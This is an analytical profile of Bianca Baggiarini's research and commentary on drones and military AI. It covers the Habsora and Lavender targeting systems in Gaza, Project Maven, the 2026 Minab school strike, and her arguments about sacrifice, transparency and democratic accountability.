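# Bianca Baggiarini's public commentary on military AI

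## Baggiarini's research on drones and military sacrifice, 2017 to 2026

Bianca Baggiarini is a sociologist who studies how drones and military artificial intelligence change war and the societies that wage it. Baggiarini lectures in international relations at Deakin University in Melbourne and also writes for general readers, most notably in a December 2023 article on Habsora, an AI system that Israel used to find bombing targets in Gaza. A journal article on military AI followed in 2024. This commentary builds on a longer academic project about the death of soldiers and what happens to a democracy when going to war no longer puts many of its own soldiers at risk.

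Baggiarini completed a doctorate in sociology at York University in Toronto in 2017, then moved to Australia for two postdoctoral posts. The first was on the ethics of military AI at UNSW Canberra, the university campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy, according to the Deakin University staff profile *Dr Bianca Baggiarini*. In the second, at the Australian National University's Strategic and Defence Studies Centre, Baggiarini taught war studies. Baggiarini became a lecturer at Deakin in 2025.

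Australia's Department of Defence funds part of Baggiarini's current research. The Deakin University profile lists a $40,390 grant, running from February 2025 to July 2027, for a joint project called "Pathways of Deterrence". One of the project's questions is how much new military machines might change deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to attack. The funding is relevant to readers because Baggiarini writes critically about military technology. However, the grant is less than one lecturer's salary for a year, and the project is separate from the one on sacrifice.

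### Drones, AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons

Baggiarini uses "remote and autonomous systems" as a broad term for military machines that people operate from a distance or that can perform some tasks without an operator. These machines raise quite different worries, which are easy to mix up.

A remotely piloted drone, such as the American Predator armed with Hellfire missiles, is an aircraft whose crew sits somewhere else. The crew may be on another continent, watching video from the aircraft, but a person still picks the target and fires. In AI-assisted targeting, software suggests or ranks targets, which people then approve or reject. Habsora, for example, reportedly recommends buildings and other sites to bomb, and the aircraft that drops the bomb may have a pilot on board. An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.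 For example, a crew might choose a stretch of coast and launch a missile that circles there until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it without anyone having chosen that particular radar.

Baggiarini's doctoral dissertation, *Drone Warfare and the Governing of Sacrifice* (2017), is mostly about drones with human pilots. But it also cites a plan for 2013 to 2038 in which the Pentagon foresaw machines that could make decisions and react without people. Baggiarini describes a gradual move from humans "in the loop", who must act before a weapon fires, to humans "on the loop", who supervise and can step in, but adds that unmanned systems still needed a good deal of human involvement. The argument about sacrifice depends on where the soldier's body is. It applies directly to the Predator drone, but much less directly to software that recommends targets, because an army whose soldiers are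 in danger can also use that software.

### How soldiers' deaths became something to avoid

Military sacrifice is the idea that citizens who fight offer their lives for the nation. A death in war becomes a sacrifice only when someone with authority calls it one, in a speech or on a monument, and the public accepts it as one. Baggiarini traces the modern version to the French Revolution, when sovereignty passed from the king to the people and the mass draft made dying for the country a citizen's duty. The state owed something in return, and in the United States this bargain reached its height with the G.I. Bill of 1944, which gave veterans hospitals, cheap mortgages and money for college.

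Vietnam put the bargain under strain. The draft ended, and the armed forces became smaller and more professional and spent more of their budget on technology. One of Baggiarini's interviewees attributed the change to cost and morale, and described draftees who deserted, took drugs and shot their officers. Politicians came to treat dead soldiers as a political danger, an attitude that scholars call casualty aversion. Baggiarini notes that it is strongest in "wars of choice", such as humanitarian interventions, and that the far heavier losses of the Second World War still count as noble. If people accept deaths in a war they believe in, then casualty aversion partly reflects what they think of the war.

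After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress authorised force against those responsible and set no end date. American leaders faced a potentially endless war in which they strongly wanted no American soldier to die. Baggiarini calls this the paradox of sacrifice, in which the state both demands sacrifice and disavows it. The vocabulary comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who contrasted a ruler's old power to kill with the modern state's interest in keeping its population alive and healthy. For Baggiarini, to "govern" sacrifice is to manage the conflict between the two, which in practice has meant fighting in ways that keep citizen soldiers out of danger.

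Hiring contractors is one of those ways. By 2016, according to figures Baggiarini takes from Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 28,626 contractors were working in Afghanistan alongside 9,800 US troops. More contractors than troops had died in Iraq and Afghanistan under President Obama. The Department of Defense had no reliable system for tracking contractor deaths, and contractors did not count toward the official caps on troop numbers, so the government could send more people than it reported. One veteran in the study had served in Iraq with the National Guard, then went to Afghanistan as a contractor in 2011 while unemployed and facing foreclosure. The contractor job did not come with a weapon, but it involved more combat than the veteran had seen as a soldier.

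Drones go further by taking the crew off the battlefield altogether. Baggiarini cites 563 strikes, most of them by drone, during Obama's two terms, compared with 57 under George W. Bush.

### What citizens no longer see

Keeping soldiers safer makes wars less accountable because the public sees less of the fighting. During the Vietnam War, Americans saw combat footage on the evening news and photographs of flag-draped coffins. Drones and contractors produce few such pictures, and governments have learned to manage the rest. A soldier who served in Iraq told Baggiarini about volunteering to talk to visiting reporters. The commanding officer, who knew the soldier's politics, said "absolutely not".

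Baggiarini also discusses witnesses, borrowing the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's definition of a witness as someone who has lived through an event from beginning to end and can testify to it. Drone campaigns have no clear beginning or end. A former member of the US drone programme compared them with the bombers of the Second World War, which dropped their bombs and left, so that people could leave the shelters and get on with their day. A drone, by contrast, can stay overhead. In a footnote, Baggiarini gives the counter-example of the German V-2 rocket, used in the same war, which gave nobody time to reach a shelter. At a drone industry convention in 2014, an American general won cheers with the line "nothing ruins a good war story like an eye witness". Baggiarini thinks the joke reflects a serious belief that a drone's camera records plain fact while human witnesses bring in politics,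 but one joke is weak evidence for that.

Drone operators see what they have done, often in more detail than a bomber pilot would. They may follow a person for days before receiving the order to kill, and then drive home to their families. Baggiarini calls this "intimacy-in-distance". Paul Rolfe, a former British drone operator, described hearing the stress of soldiers on the ground and then stepping outside in Las Vegas in the middle of the day. A former member of the US programme said that other airmen dismissed the work as playing video games. Operators can suffer real harm, but not the kind that countries commemorate with monuments.

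Baggiarini concludes that sacrifice used to restrain violence and now does so less. The reasoning is roughly that when citizens die in a war, leaders have to explain what the deaths are for, and families can reject the explanation. If almost no citizens die, the question rarely comes up, and the violence can spread without anyone at home having to give it a meaning.

The dissertation opens with a January 2017 raid by American special forces on a village in Yemen. The raid killed twenty-five civilians, nine of them children under thirteen, and one American, the Navy SEAL Ryan Owens. Owens's father refused to meet President Trump and called the raid a "stupid mission". He said that for two years the United States had used only missiles and drones in Yemen, "because there was not a target worth one American life". By the count Baggiarini quotes, more than 182 strikes there since 2002 had killed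 815 people, but a public quarrel between a grieving family and the White House came only after an American died.

But after Owens's death, Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that anyone who questioned the raid's success did a disservice to Owens's life. He used the language of sacrifice to protect the operation from criticism. Baggiarini acknowledges that sacrifice has historically both justified violence and limited it. Her argument therefore depends on which effect is larger, and the dissertation offers no way to tell. The two world wars, when the sacrifice of citizens was most public, suggest that it may do little to limit violence.

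Between late 2013 and early 2017, Baggiarini conducted twenty interviews, by phone or Skype, with people in the United States, Canada and Europe. Some were drone lobbyists, consultants and security experts, and others were veterans, anti-drone activists and two former soldiers whom the media called whistleblowers. None were people living where the drones flew. Baggiarini eventually became more interested in how the interviewees talked than in what they reported, and noticed that advocates spoke of efficiency and clean warfare while critics spoke of trauma. The dissertation also draws on speeches, news reports and industry material. This is a reasonable way to study how people make killing sound acceptable, but it cannot establish that drones cause more wars. Baggiarini says the aim is to trace things that happen together, without claiming that one directly caused another.

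University of Toronto Press published Baggiarini's book *Governing Military Sacrifice* in February 2026. It keeps the dissertation's frame, including the turn after Vietnam and the pairing of drones with private contractors. The dissertation emphasized how the old bargain over military sacrifice broke down, and ended by proposing the term "non-sacrificial war" for what drones and contractors produce together. According to Deakin University's notice for a July seminar on the book, also titled *Governing Military Sacrifice* (2026), Baggiarini now asks whether war requires citizens to offer themselves at all, and examines the social, ethical and political consequences of wanting to use violence in a "post-sacrificial world".

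### Is it wrong to keep soldiers safe?

A strong objection to this is that protecting your own soldiers is good. A commander who can do a job without risking a crew should do it that way, and it would be wrong to send soldiers into gunfire so that voters pay closer attention to foreign policy. Owens's father made roughly this complaint. Keeping crews safe may also help civilians. One of Baggiarini's interviewees pointed out that a drone can watch a target for a long time and wait for a clear shot, which a jet short of fuel cannot do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Baggiarini cites, has gone further and argued that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do.

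Baggiarini does not deny that saving these lives is good. The Deakin University profile describes the attempt to escape injury and death in war as an ethical good "on the surface", but raises the question of what a society puts at stake by pursuing it, especially in how it remembers its wars. In the dissertation, she specifies that the lives saved are the ones on "our side". Withdrawing soldiers from a conflict does not end the violence. Air attacks in Afghanistan rose sharply while Obama was withdrawing most of the troops, and contractors kept dying there with far less public notice. A government that counts only its own uniformed dead can report almost no deaths while other people are still being killed.

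The accounting point seems right, and it shows that a low casualty figure for one side is a poor measure of how violent a war is. Testing Baggiarini's larger claim, that safety for soldiers leads to more violence overall, requires a comparison with what the United States would have done without drones. It might have done nothing in some places and fought a ground war in others, and a ground war could easily have killed more people than the strikes did. The increase from 57 strikes to 563 is consistent with either possibility, because Obama was moving away from ground wars over the same years.

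## The December 2023 article on Israel's Habsora targeting system

On 30 November 2023, nearly eight weeks into Israel's war in Gaza, +972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham's account of how the Israeli military chose what to bomb. Abraham had interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, one of whom used the phrase in the title. They said the army now accepted far more civilian deaths per strike and was bombing tower blocks, public buildings and the family homes of junior Hamas members. Software called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", helped keep the army supplied with targets.

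Baggiarini responded the following week in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. The short article uses Habsora as its main example of how AI is changing war, and ends by calling on militaries to keep machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) out of targeting. Some of its claims have held up better than others, partly because little was known about Habsora at the time.

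### What Habsora does

Habsora searches intercepted messages, satellite images, drone footage and other records for places that an armed group might be using. It suggests a building or a tunnel, an analyst checks the suggestion, a more senior officer approves the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. This makes it AI-assisted targeting rather than an autonomous weapon. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation 14 months into the war. It described an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes.

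A separate system, Lavender, scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Abraham revealed it in April 2024, four months after Baggiarini's article.

Outsiders disagree about how much of the work the software does. After the first reports, Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, argued in *Israel’s Targeting AI* that even Israel's military was unlikely to use a system as sophisticated and independent as the one in the news. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software pointed to places that deserved a closer look and people created the targets. In mid-2024, after the Lavender reports, Sylvia partly revised this view. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argued that the large number of strikes suggested people were not examining each target thoroughly, though nobody could confirm the reports without access to the systems.

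In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) said the claim that its software selects targets is completely false. It said analysts identify every target and may not rely on a Habsora suggestion alone. In November 2023, however, its spokesperson had promoted Habsora as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace". Soldiers also told the Post that practice fell short of the rules. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the predictions.

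Baggiarini mostly takes the early reports at face value. She uses "reportedly" for some of Habsora's abilities and cites a former head of the Israeli military for the rate at which the system produces targets, but she does not question that rate.

### Speed and the OODA loop

Soldiers often describe decisions in combat as an OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that gets through the loop faster can act before its enemy has worked out what is happening. Baggiarini argues that this encourages militaries to treat deliberation as a delay. AI makes the loop even faster, and the people running the AI systems sit at a safe distance from the fighting, a concern from Baggiarini's earlier work on military sacrifice. Baggiarini asks where ethical thinking fits into this process.

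Faster software can give analysts more time to think. An analyst who finds a buried rocket in 30 minutes could spend the rest of the week working out who lives above it. The OODA loop also fits a dogfight better than it fits this bombing campaign. Apartment blocks do not move, and Hamas had no real air defences, so Israel could often have taken longer. Abraham's sources say the army used the time to find more targets. One compared the targeting division to a factory, where analysts had no time to examine targets closely and felt their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Baggiarini was right to worry about haste, but much of it here came from the people in charge.

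The article's main evidence for the speed of AI is that human analysts might produce 50 bombing targets in Gaza in a year, while Habsora can produce 100 in a day. At that rate, Habsora would produce 36,500 a year, 730 times as many.

The figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, in the June 2023 Ynet interview *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. Kochavi was talking about an 11-day operation in Gaza in May 2021. The "machine" that generated 100 targets a day was a directorate of hundreds of officers and soldiers who used AI, and Kochavi did not name Habsora. The 730-fold figure therefore compares an ordinary year in the past with a large new organisation working at full capacity during a war. It cannot be used to measure how much of the increase came from software.

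Other estimates are much lower. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, gave different estimates to Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, and Serhan (2024), in *How Israel Uses AI in Gaza*. Kochavi had also given a far smaller figure at a conference in 2022, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did in a year’*.

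| Estimate | Before | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, in Ynet | 50 in a year | 100 in a day | 730 times |
| Mimran, in Brumfiel | 50 to 100 in 300 days | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| Mimran, in Serhan | 200 to 250 in about 250 days | The same number in a week | About 36 times |
| Kochavi, in JNS | A year's targets | The same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |

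Even Mimran's figures may apply only to the 2021 operation. Press reports said Habsora produced about 200 targets in those 11 days, almost exactly the rate Mimran gave Brumfiel.

The number of strikes rose much less than one would expect from the headline figure. Israel hit 3,400 targets in 22 days in 2008, or about 155 a day, long before Habsora existed, so it must have been finding targets faster than 50 a year. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war it hit 15,000, or about 430 a day, which is two to four times the daily rate in each of the four previous operations.

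But in the earlier wars the air force ran out of useful targets within a few weeks. According to the Post's sources, the same thing began to happen in 2023, and the military used Habsora to refill the target list and keep bombing. This is better evidence for Baggiarini's concern than the 730-fold increase, because it suggests that AI removed a practical limit on how long an air campaign could last.

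### Trust in the machine's suggestions

Baggiarini also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. The article supports this with the name Habsora, which evokes the infallible word of God, but a name is weak evidence of how analysts behave.

Better evidence came later, when officers told Abraham that they deferred to Lavender although they knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. One spent about 20 seconds on each target and might check only that the person was male. Adil Haque, a scholar of the laws of war, told Serhan that the law presumes a person is a civilian until there is strong evidence otherwise, but that an analyst who starts from a machine's list may presume the opposite.

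A 20-second check might also mean that the officer was tired or had orders to hurry. Sylvia thinks it was probably a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve targets and fatigue. Nobody has separated these causes, and they call for different remedies. Training analysts to doubt the software will not help much if their commander wants 100 targets by the evening. The Post also reports longer checks, with reviews of recommendations from Habsora or Lavender taking from three minutes to five hours.

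### Who counts as a combatant

Baggiarini explains that machine learning works by resemblance. If a person is similar enough to people whom the military has already labelled as combatants, the software may label that person a combatant too. This description is slightly inaccurate for Habsora, which mainly recommends buildings, but it fits Lavender well, a system that no journalist had yet reported on.

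Human Rights Watch (2024) described how such a system probably works, drawing on a presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer. Engineers give the algorithm data on some suspected militants and on a much larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm finds traits that the suspects share, then looks for other people who have them. These traits might include belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or changing phones and addresses often, which civilians in a war zone also do.

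Habsora had a related problem in 2021. An American group that studied that year's operation found that the Israeli military had kept no data on the possible targets its analysts rejected, so the software had many examples of targets but none of rejected ones.

The article's best argument is that "combatant" is a contested category, while algorithms do best with concepts that are objective and stable. Suppose a man joined Hamas but drifted away two years ago, or works for the government it runs. More data about his phone calls will not settle whether soldiers may kill him, because the disagreement is about who counts as a combatant. Some soldiers thought Lavender's matches were accurate but worried that nobody was checking whether the people were still active members.

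The argument also makes Lavender's error rate look less informative. The system reportedly listed 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. But that rate depends on who counts as a militant, and a looser definition would lower it without making civilians any safer.

Baggiarini admits that human analysts face the same difficulty. But software can apply one bad definition to a whole population within hours, whereas a confused analyst gets some cases wrong.

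Baggiarini also makes a weaker argument, based on the war on terror. Some people say that machine learning will make strikes more precise, and Baggiarini replies that the civilian toll in that war was high despite promises of precision. Most strikes in that war relied on guided weapons and human analysts, so they provide little evidence about machine learning. They do show that a weapon can hit what its crew aimed at and still kill the wrong people.

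It has since emerged that some of the later strikes did involve machine learning. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the United States began using Project Maven, a programme that includes software for spotting people and vehicles in drone footage, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. During a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and tearing off a third man's arm. The software had correctly found a vehicle, but the fatal mistake was about who was inside, which is much closer to Baggiarini's argument about categories than to the one about precision.

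Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction and found no sign that the software reduced it. The military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so the rise may have had other causes.

### Responsibility and the law

Baggiarini says there may be no way to know who or what "authored" an AI system's output, and that AI can conceal the decisions behind an act of violence. The Post's reporting supports part of this. Senior Israeli commanders received intelligence reports that did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or human sources. One former official doubted that the person writing the report knew either.

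But people can know who ordered a building's destruction without knowing why it was on a target list. Israeli commanders approve the strikes, and Abraham's sources said the target files showed how many civilians an attack on a home was likely to kill. People also set the limits on civilian deaths, so the rise in those limits can be explained without an algorithm. Mimran told the Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. In the recent war, soldiers reported a figure of about 15 for a low-level militant.

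The article is also pessimistic about regulation. Engineers keep changing software after lawyers have reviewed it, and Baggiarini adds that some weapons may update themselves. This is a problem for anyone who has to approve a weapon in advance, but less of a problem for judging a particular strike, because the laws of war already apply to any weapon or tool. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain.

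Baggiarini is right that estimating deaths does not determine whether a strike is legal or ethical. The estimates in Gaza could also be crude. One unit had to assess about 50 buildings by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower and dividing that count by the area's normal population. If the result was 25% or less, the system showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose phone battery had died.

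### Does the recommendation follow?

Baggiarini concludes that machine learning is "best kept separate from targeting practices" until trust in governments, institutions and militaries recovers, and until ethical and political scrutiny ensures that force is a last resort.

This goes further than the arguments support. If software cannot settle who is a combatant, militaries should not use it to score people, but it might still be good at finding rocket launchers or warning a commander that a building is full. If the problem is haste, an army could require longer checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) makes this case, arguing that Habsora and Lavender could be a useful starting point if Israel employed enough analysts to investigate each recommendation.

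The condition about trust is also strange, because the public's trust in an army may not match how well its software and checks work. Baggiarini does not explain how to tell when trust has recovered enough, or why targeting would be safer once it had.

A better argument for the recommendation than the article's is that a flat ban may be easier to enforce than a promise to be careful. Armies want these tools because they are fast, and an army at war will be tempted to drop the checks that made them acceptable. Israel loosened its checks almost immediately. Sylvia, who does not think AI targeting is inherently inhumane, concluded that Israel had used it to expand and speed up its strikes instead of refining them.

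Much of the harm in Gaza would have happened even under a ban. About half of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days were "power targets", tower blocks and public buildings hit partly to put pressure on Hamas through civilians. Abraham told Serhan that the largest cause of civilian deaths was the decision to bomb private homes systematically. People made that decision and used AI to carry it out on a much larger scale.

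### The forecast and the 2026 Iran war

The article ends by predicting that the world's armies will move in the opposite direction from the one Baggiarini recommends. The forecast was fairly safe, since militaries had been experimenting with AI for more than a decade, and it has come true in the largest of them. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a later product of Project Maven, to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons.

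On that first day, American missiles fired using outdated targeting data hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission put the death toll at 157, and at least 123 of the dead were children. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school stood on the same block as buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy, on land that had once been part of the base.

Accounts still differ on why nobody caught the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was lost because military computer systems did not share information. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), blamed senior officials for ignoring repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Bloomberg's investigation also blamed staffing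 cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's summary of that investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), has a headline that implies AI was the only cause, which Bloomberg's findings do not support.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both could easily be true. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

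Minab is a poor example of software mistaking a civilian for a combatant, because the record was out of date before any AI used it. It fits the worry about speed better, although people had years to correct the record. An army that plans to hit 1,000 targets in a day has to verify 1,000 records, and AI makes it much easier to add targets than to check them.

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar at Georgia Tech and former US Navy intelligence officer, sees the war as evidence that human judgement still matters. Lindsay argues in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them, and that the American military could use AI this way only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people. The accounts of Minab mostly fit this view, because they describe lost notes, ignored warnings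 and missing staff. If so, removing the software would not have fixed the record, though a slower campaign might have given someone another chance to notice the error.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, drew a different lesson than Baggiarini did. It tightened its targeting procedures after the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the AI checks work, they could prevent a strike on another school that an old database lists as a naval base, but a strict separation of machine learning from targeting would rule out such checks.

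## How the article was picked up and what Baggiarini argued next

An Indian newspaper reprinted the Habsora article, and The Conversation later linked to it. Neither discussed its argument, and there is no known published reply. Baggiarini then wrote for scholars and officials, shifting from how armies choose targets to how governments decide to go to war.

### The reprint, the link and a newspaper quotation

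On 10 December 2023, the Daily Excelsior, an English-language newspaper in Jammu, India, republished The Conversation's *Israel's AI can produce 100 bombing targets a day in Gaza* under the same headline. The Conversation lets other outlets republish its articles for free, and a reprint doesn't show that anyone checked the article's claims.

The Daily Excelsior credited The Conversation but did not name Baggiarini in the text, so readers could not tell from it whose work "my research" referred to. The newspaper also cut the passages near the end about regulation, casualty estimates and public trust, but kept the recommendation for a ban that follows them. In the original, the recommendation opens with "until then", meaning until trust recovers and force is a last resort. In the newspaper's version, those words come straight after a prediction that AI and the countermeasures to it will feed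 a loop of escalating militarisation, so the sentence no longer makes sense and Indian readers were not told the condition for lifting the ban.

In April 2024, The Conversation linked to Baggiarini's piece in an article about Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people. The link was a "read more" line below a paragraph on Habsora. The Lavender article raises some of the same concerns as Baggiarini's piece, including that soldiers accept AI suggestions with barely any scrutiny, but it bases them on the new reporting on Gaza and does not mention Baggiarini.

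Baggiarini had probably raised the worry about speed in the press before the Habsora article. The Canberra Times quoted her, then at the Australian National University, in an article that ran with its coverage of the defence review the Australian government published in April 2023. She said that technology was likely to speed up war until "humans can no longer keep up", and that a decision about a hypersonic missile might have to be made in seconds. Because countries develop weapons faster than they write laws, she wanted ethics and law "at the start of the conversation".

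The missile example is a much better reason to automate missile defence than to automate retaliation. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers 1,000 kilometres in roughly ten minutes. A ship that detects one 40 kilometres away has less than half a minute, so its crew may well need a machine to fire back in time. But a government can usually wait until after the missile lands to decide whether to go to war over the attack.

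That quotation is Baggiarini's only other documented press comment on military AI, and it is not about hype around autonomous weapons. Baggiarini's Deakin University staff profile lists no media commentary. The Habsora article remains the main piece of commentary.

### From choosing targets to going to war

Scholars use "resort to force" for a state's decision to go to war, as distinct from decisions about how to fight it. Israeli analysts use Habsora in a war that is already under way, but Baggiarini's article also touched on the decision to go to war. She wrote that AI could make it easier to enter a conflict and harder for each side in a crisis to signal its intentions or read the other's.

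Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard edited a special issue of the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* on this subject. *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), their introduction to the issue, says that AI so far has only a limited and indirect effect on decisions to start wars. Erskine and Miller expect a more direct effect, which could come through automated self-defence, where a machine responds to an attack by itself, or through software that advises leaders on decisions. They call this inevitable, because AI is spreading through other kinds of decisions and governments feel they have to match their rivals.

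"Inevitable" seems too strong for the direct version, since a government could use AI to sort satellite pictures and still refuse to consult it on whether to invade. The indirect version is hardly a forecast, because leaders base decisions on intelligence, and software that filters the intelligence affects those decisions even if no leader sees its output.

### In-visibility, anonymity and fragmentation

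One of the twelve articles that follow the introduction is Baggiarini's *Algorithmic war and the dangers of in-visibility, anonymity, and fragmentation* (2024). It is about the "black box" problem, which is that people often cannot tell how a machine learning system got from its data to its answer. The usual remedy is algorithmic transparency, which means letting outsiders see the code, training data or test results, or building software that can explain its outputs. Baggiarini argues that the desire for this kind of transparency is misguided because it overlooks political and social practices that hide things however open the software is.

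The three practices named in the title closely match Baggiarini's warning in the Habsora article that AI helps people in war stay anonymous, hides the decisions behind violence and spreads them across complex systems. To illustrate the terms, suppose a government fears an attack by its neighbour. Its software searches satellite images and intercepted messages, then reports an 80% chance of an attack within two days. The cabinet orders a pre-emptive strike, and the prime minister tells parliament that the intelligence was clear.

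Baggiarini uses "in-visibility", with a hyphen, to mean that the same technology exposes some things and hides others. The satellites show every truck leaving the neighbour's barracks, but not whether the drivers have orders to invade or to join an exercise, and the public doesn't see the trucks or the reasoning.

Anonymity means that nobody's name is attached to the 80%. Parliament doesn't know which engineer picked the training data, which contractor labelled the images or which officer decided how high the number had to be before it went to the cabinet.

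Fragmentation means that the decision is split among so many people that no one is responsible for the whole. The engineer only built a model, the officer only passed on a number, and the ministers only followed the intelligence, so each can truthfully say that someone else made the judgement that mattered.

If the government publishes the code, citizens can learn how the program turned truck movements into a probability. They still won't know why the cabinet thought 80% was enough to start a war, whether anyone suggested phoning the neighbour, or which ministers objected. People made those judgements outside the software, so the code doesn't record them.

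This is the best part of Baggiarini's argument, and the reporting on Gaza supports it. Journalists learned about the looser limits on civilian deaths and the weaker checks on targets from soldiers who described their orders, and might not have found either in Lavender's code.

Baggiarini concludes that AI-enabled decisions to go to war are likely to undermine democratic legitimacy, which is roughly the public's reason to accept that a decision was properly made by people accountable to them. In June 2024 she gave a conference talk with nearly the same title as the article. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2024) adds a warning about "technological authoritarianism" and says that democratic norms need "multiplicity and struggle". This might matter in the invented cabinet, where a minister who doubts a general can ask the general questions but would find it harder to know how to challenge the 80%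 figure.

In the same talk, however, Baggiarini says that the three practices already define the way the United States makes war. If so, it is unclear how much AI adds. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and they made that mistake without machine learning. An Australian government can already send forces to war without a vote in parliament. AI would make matters worse only if it gave leaders a new excuse, and a number that looks objective might be one. This fear is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, because no government is known to have defended a war by pointing to an algorithm.

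### The case for transparency

Baggiarini's objection works against people who think open software would make a war legitimate, but much less well against people who want open software so they can find mistakes.

If the fictional government's software had been trained on many real attacks and few harmless exercises, it might mistake an exercise for an attack. A tester who could inspect the training data might notice the imbalance before anyone fired. Habsora lacked data on rejected targets, the kind of fault that technical transparency can reveal.

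Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes a practical case for openness in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a 2025 report that Erskine prepared for the Australian government. Deeks lists several ways AI could lead a state into an unlawful attack. Engineers might train the system badly, another state might poison its data, or two countries' systems might interact in ways nobody intended. The attack would probably break international law unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or had another recognised legal excuse.

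A government that had never examined how its software worked would struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable. Deeks therefore recommends contracts that give the military a good understanding of a system's data, training and limitations. She also wants governments to be open about their reviews of AI errors, using reviews of civilian casualties as a model.

In a separate brief in the report, Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University recommends that rival nuclear-armed states be more transparent with each other by exchanging data and doing joint research on AI safety. This could help even if voters never saw any of it, because a state that knows its rival's software cannot launch missiles has one less reason to panic in a crisis.

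Political openness also depends partly on technical openness. To judge whether the hypothetical cabinet was reckless to trust the 80% figure, Parliament needs to know how often earlier warnings were wrong. Baggiarini is right that publishing code is not enough, but "misguided" is too strong.

By 2025 Baggiarini's position was easier to defend. In her brief for the report Erskine prepared, she accepts that transparency is part of democratic legitimacy. She objects only to putting technical transparency first or pursuing it at the expense of social and political transparency, and she recommends pursuing them together. She may have changed her mind or chosen milder words for an audience of officials. Either way, a government could follow both her advice and Deeks's.

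### The recommendations to Australia and the United Nations

The 2025 report came out of a two-and-a-half-year research project with 22 researchers and funding from Australia's Department of Defence. Nine senior officials from Defence and three other departments attended a roundtable in July 2024 and commented on the policy briefs. This is much better evidence that Baggiarini's work reached government than anything known about the Habsora article. It does not show that the officials agreed, and Erskine notes that the authors alone are responsible for what the briefs say.

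The project dealt with four problems that AI might bring to decisions about war: machines displacing human judgement, automation bias, software whose workings nobody can see, and disruption to organisations and chains of command. Baggiarini wrote one of the four briefs on the third problem. The brief lists as its research the 2024 journal article and "A King above the Law", a paper on "autocratic intelligence" that Baggiarini presented at the project's workshop that July. It does not list the Habsora article.

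Three recommendations in the report are Baggiarini's. The main one is that social and political transparency should accompany any attempt to make AI transparent. This follows directly from the journal article, but the brief does not specify what a government should disclose. In the invented case, it might mean publishing the legal advice, recording which ministers approved the strike and holding a debate in parliament before the strike. Baggiarini also adds "to the extent possible", and a government that wants to keep its reasons secret will usually say it can disclose very little.

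Baggiarini also recommends that the Australian Defence Force strengthen its commitment to its people and to international law as it adopts AI, and that governments counter militarisation through diplomacy and partnerships for peace. These may be good ideas, but their merit has little to do with machine learning. The advice on militarisation at least suggests that Defence funding did not make Baggiarini timid.

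The brief supports these recommendations with the claim that "war and democracy are opposed". That is hard to reconcile with Baggiarini's earlier account of the French Revolution, in which mass armies and popular government developed together. War does encourage secrecy and concentrated power, which can damage a democracy, and this narrower claim is enough to support the recommendations.

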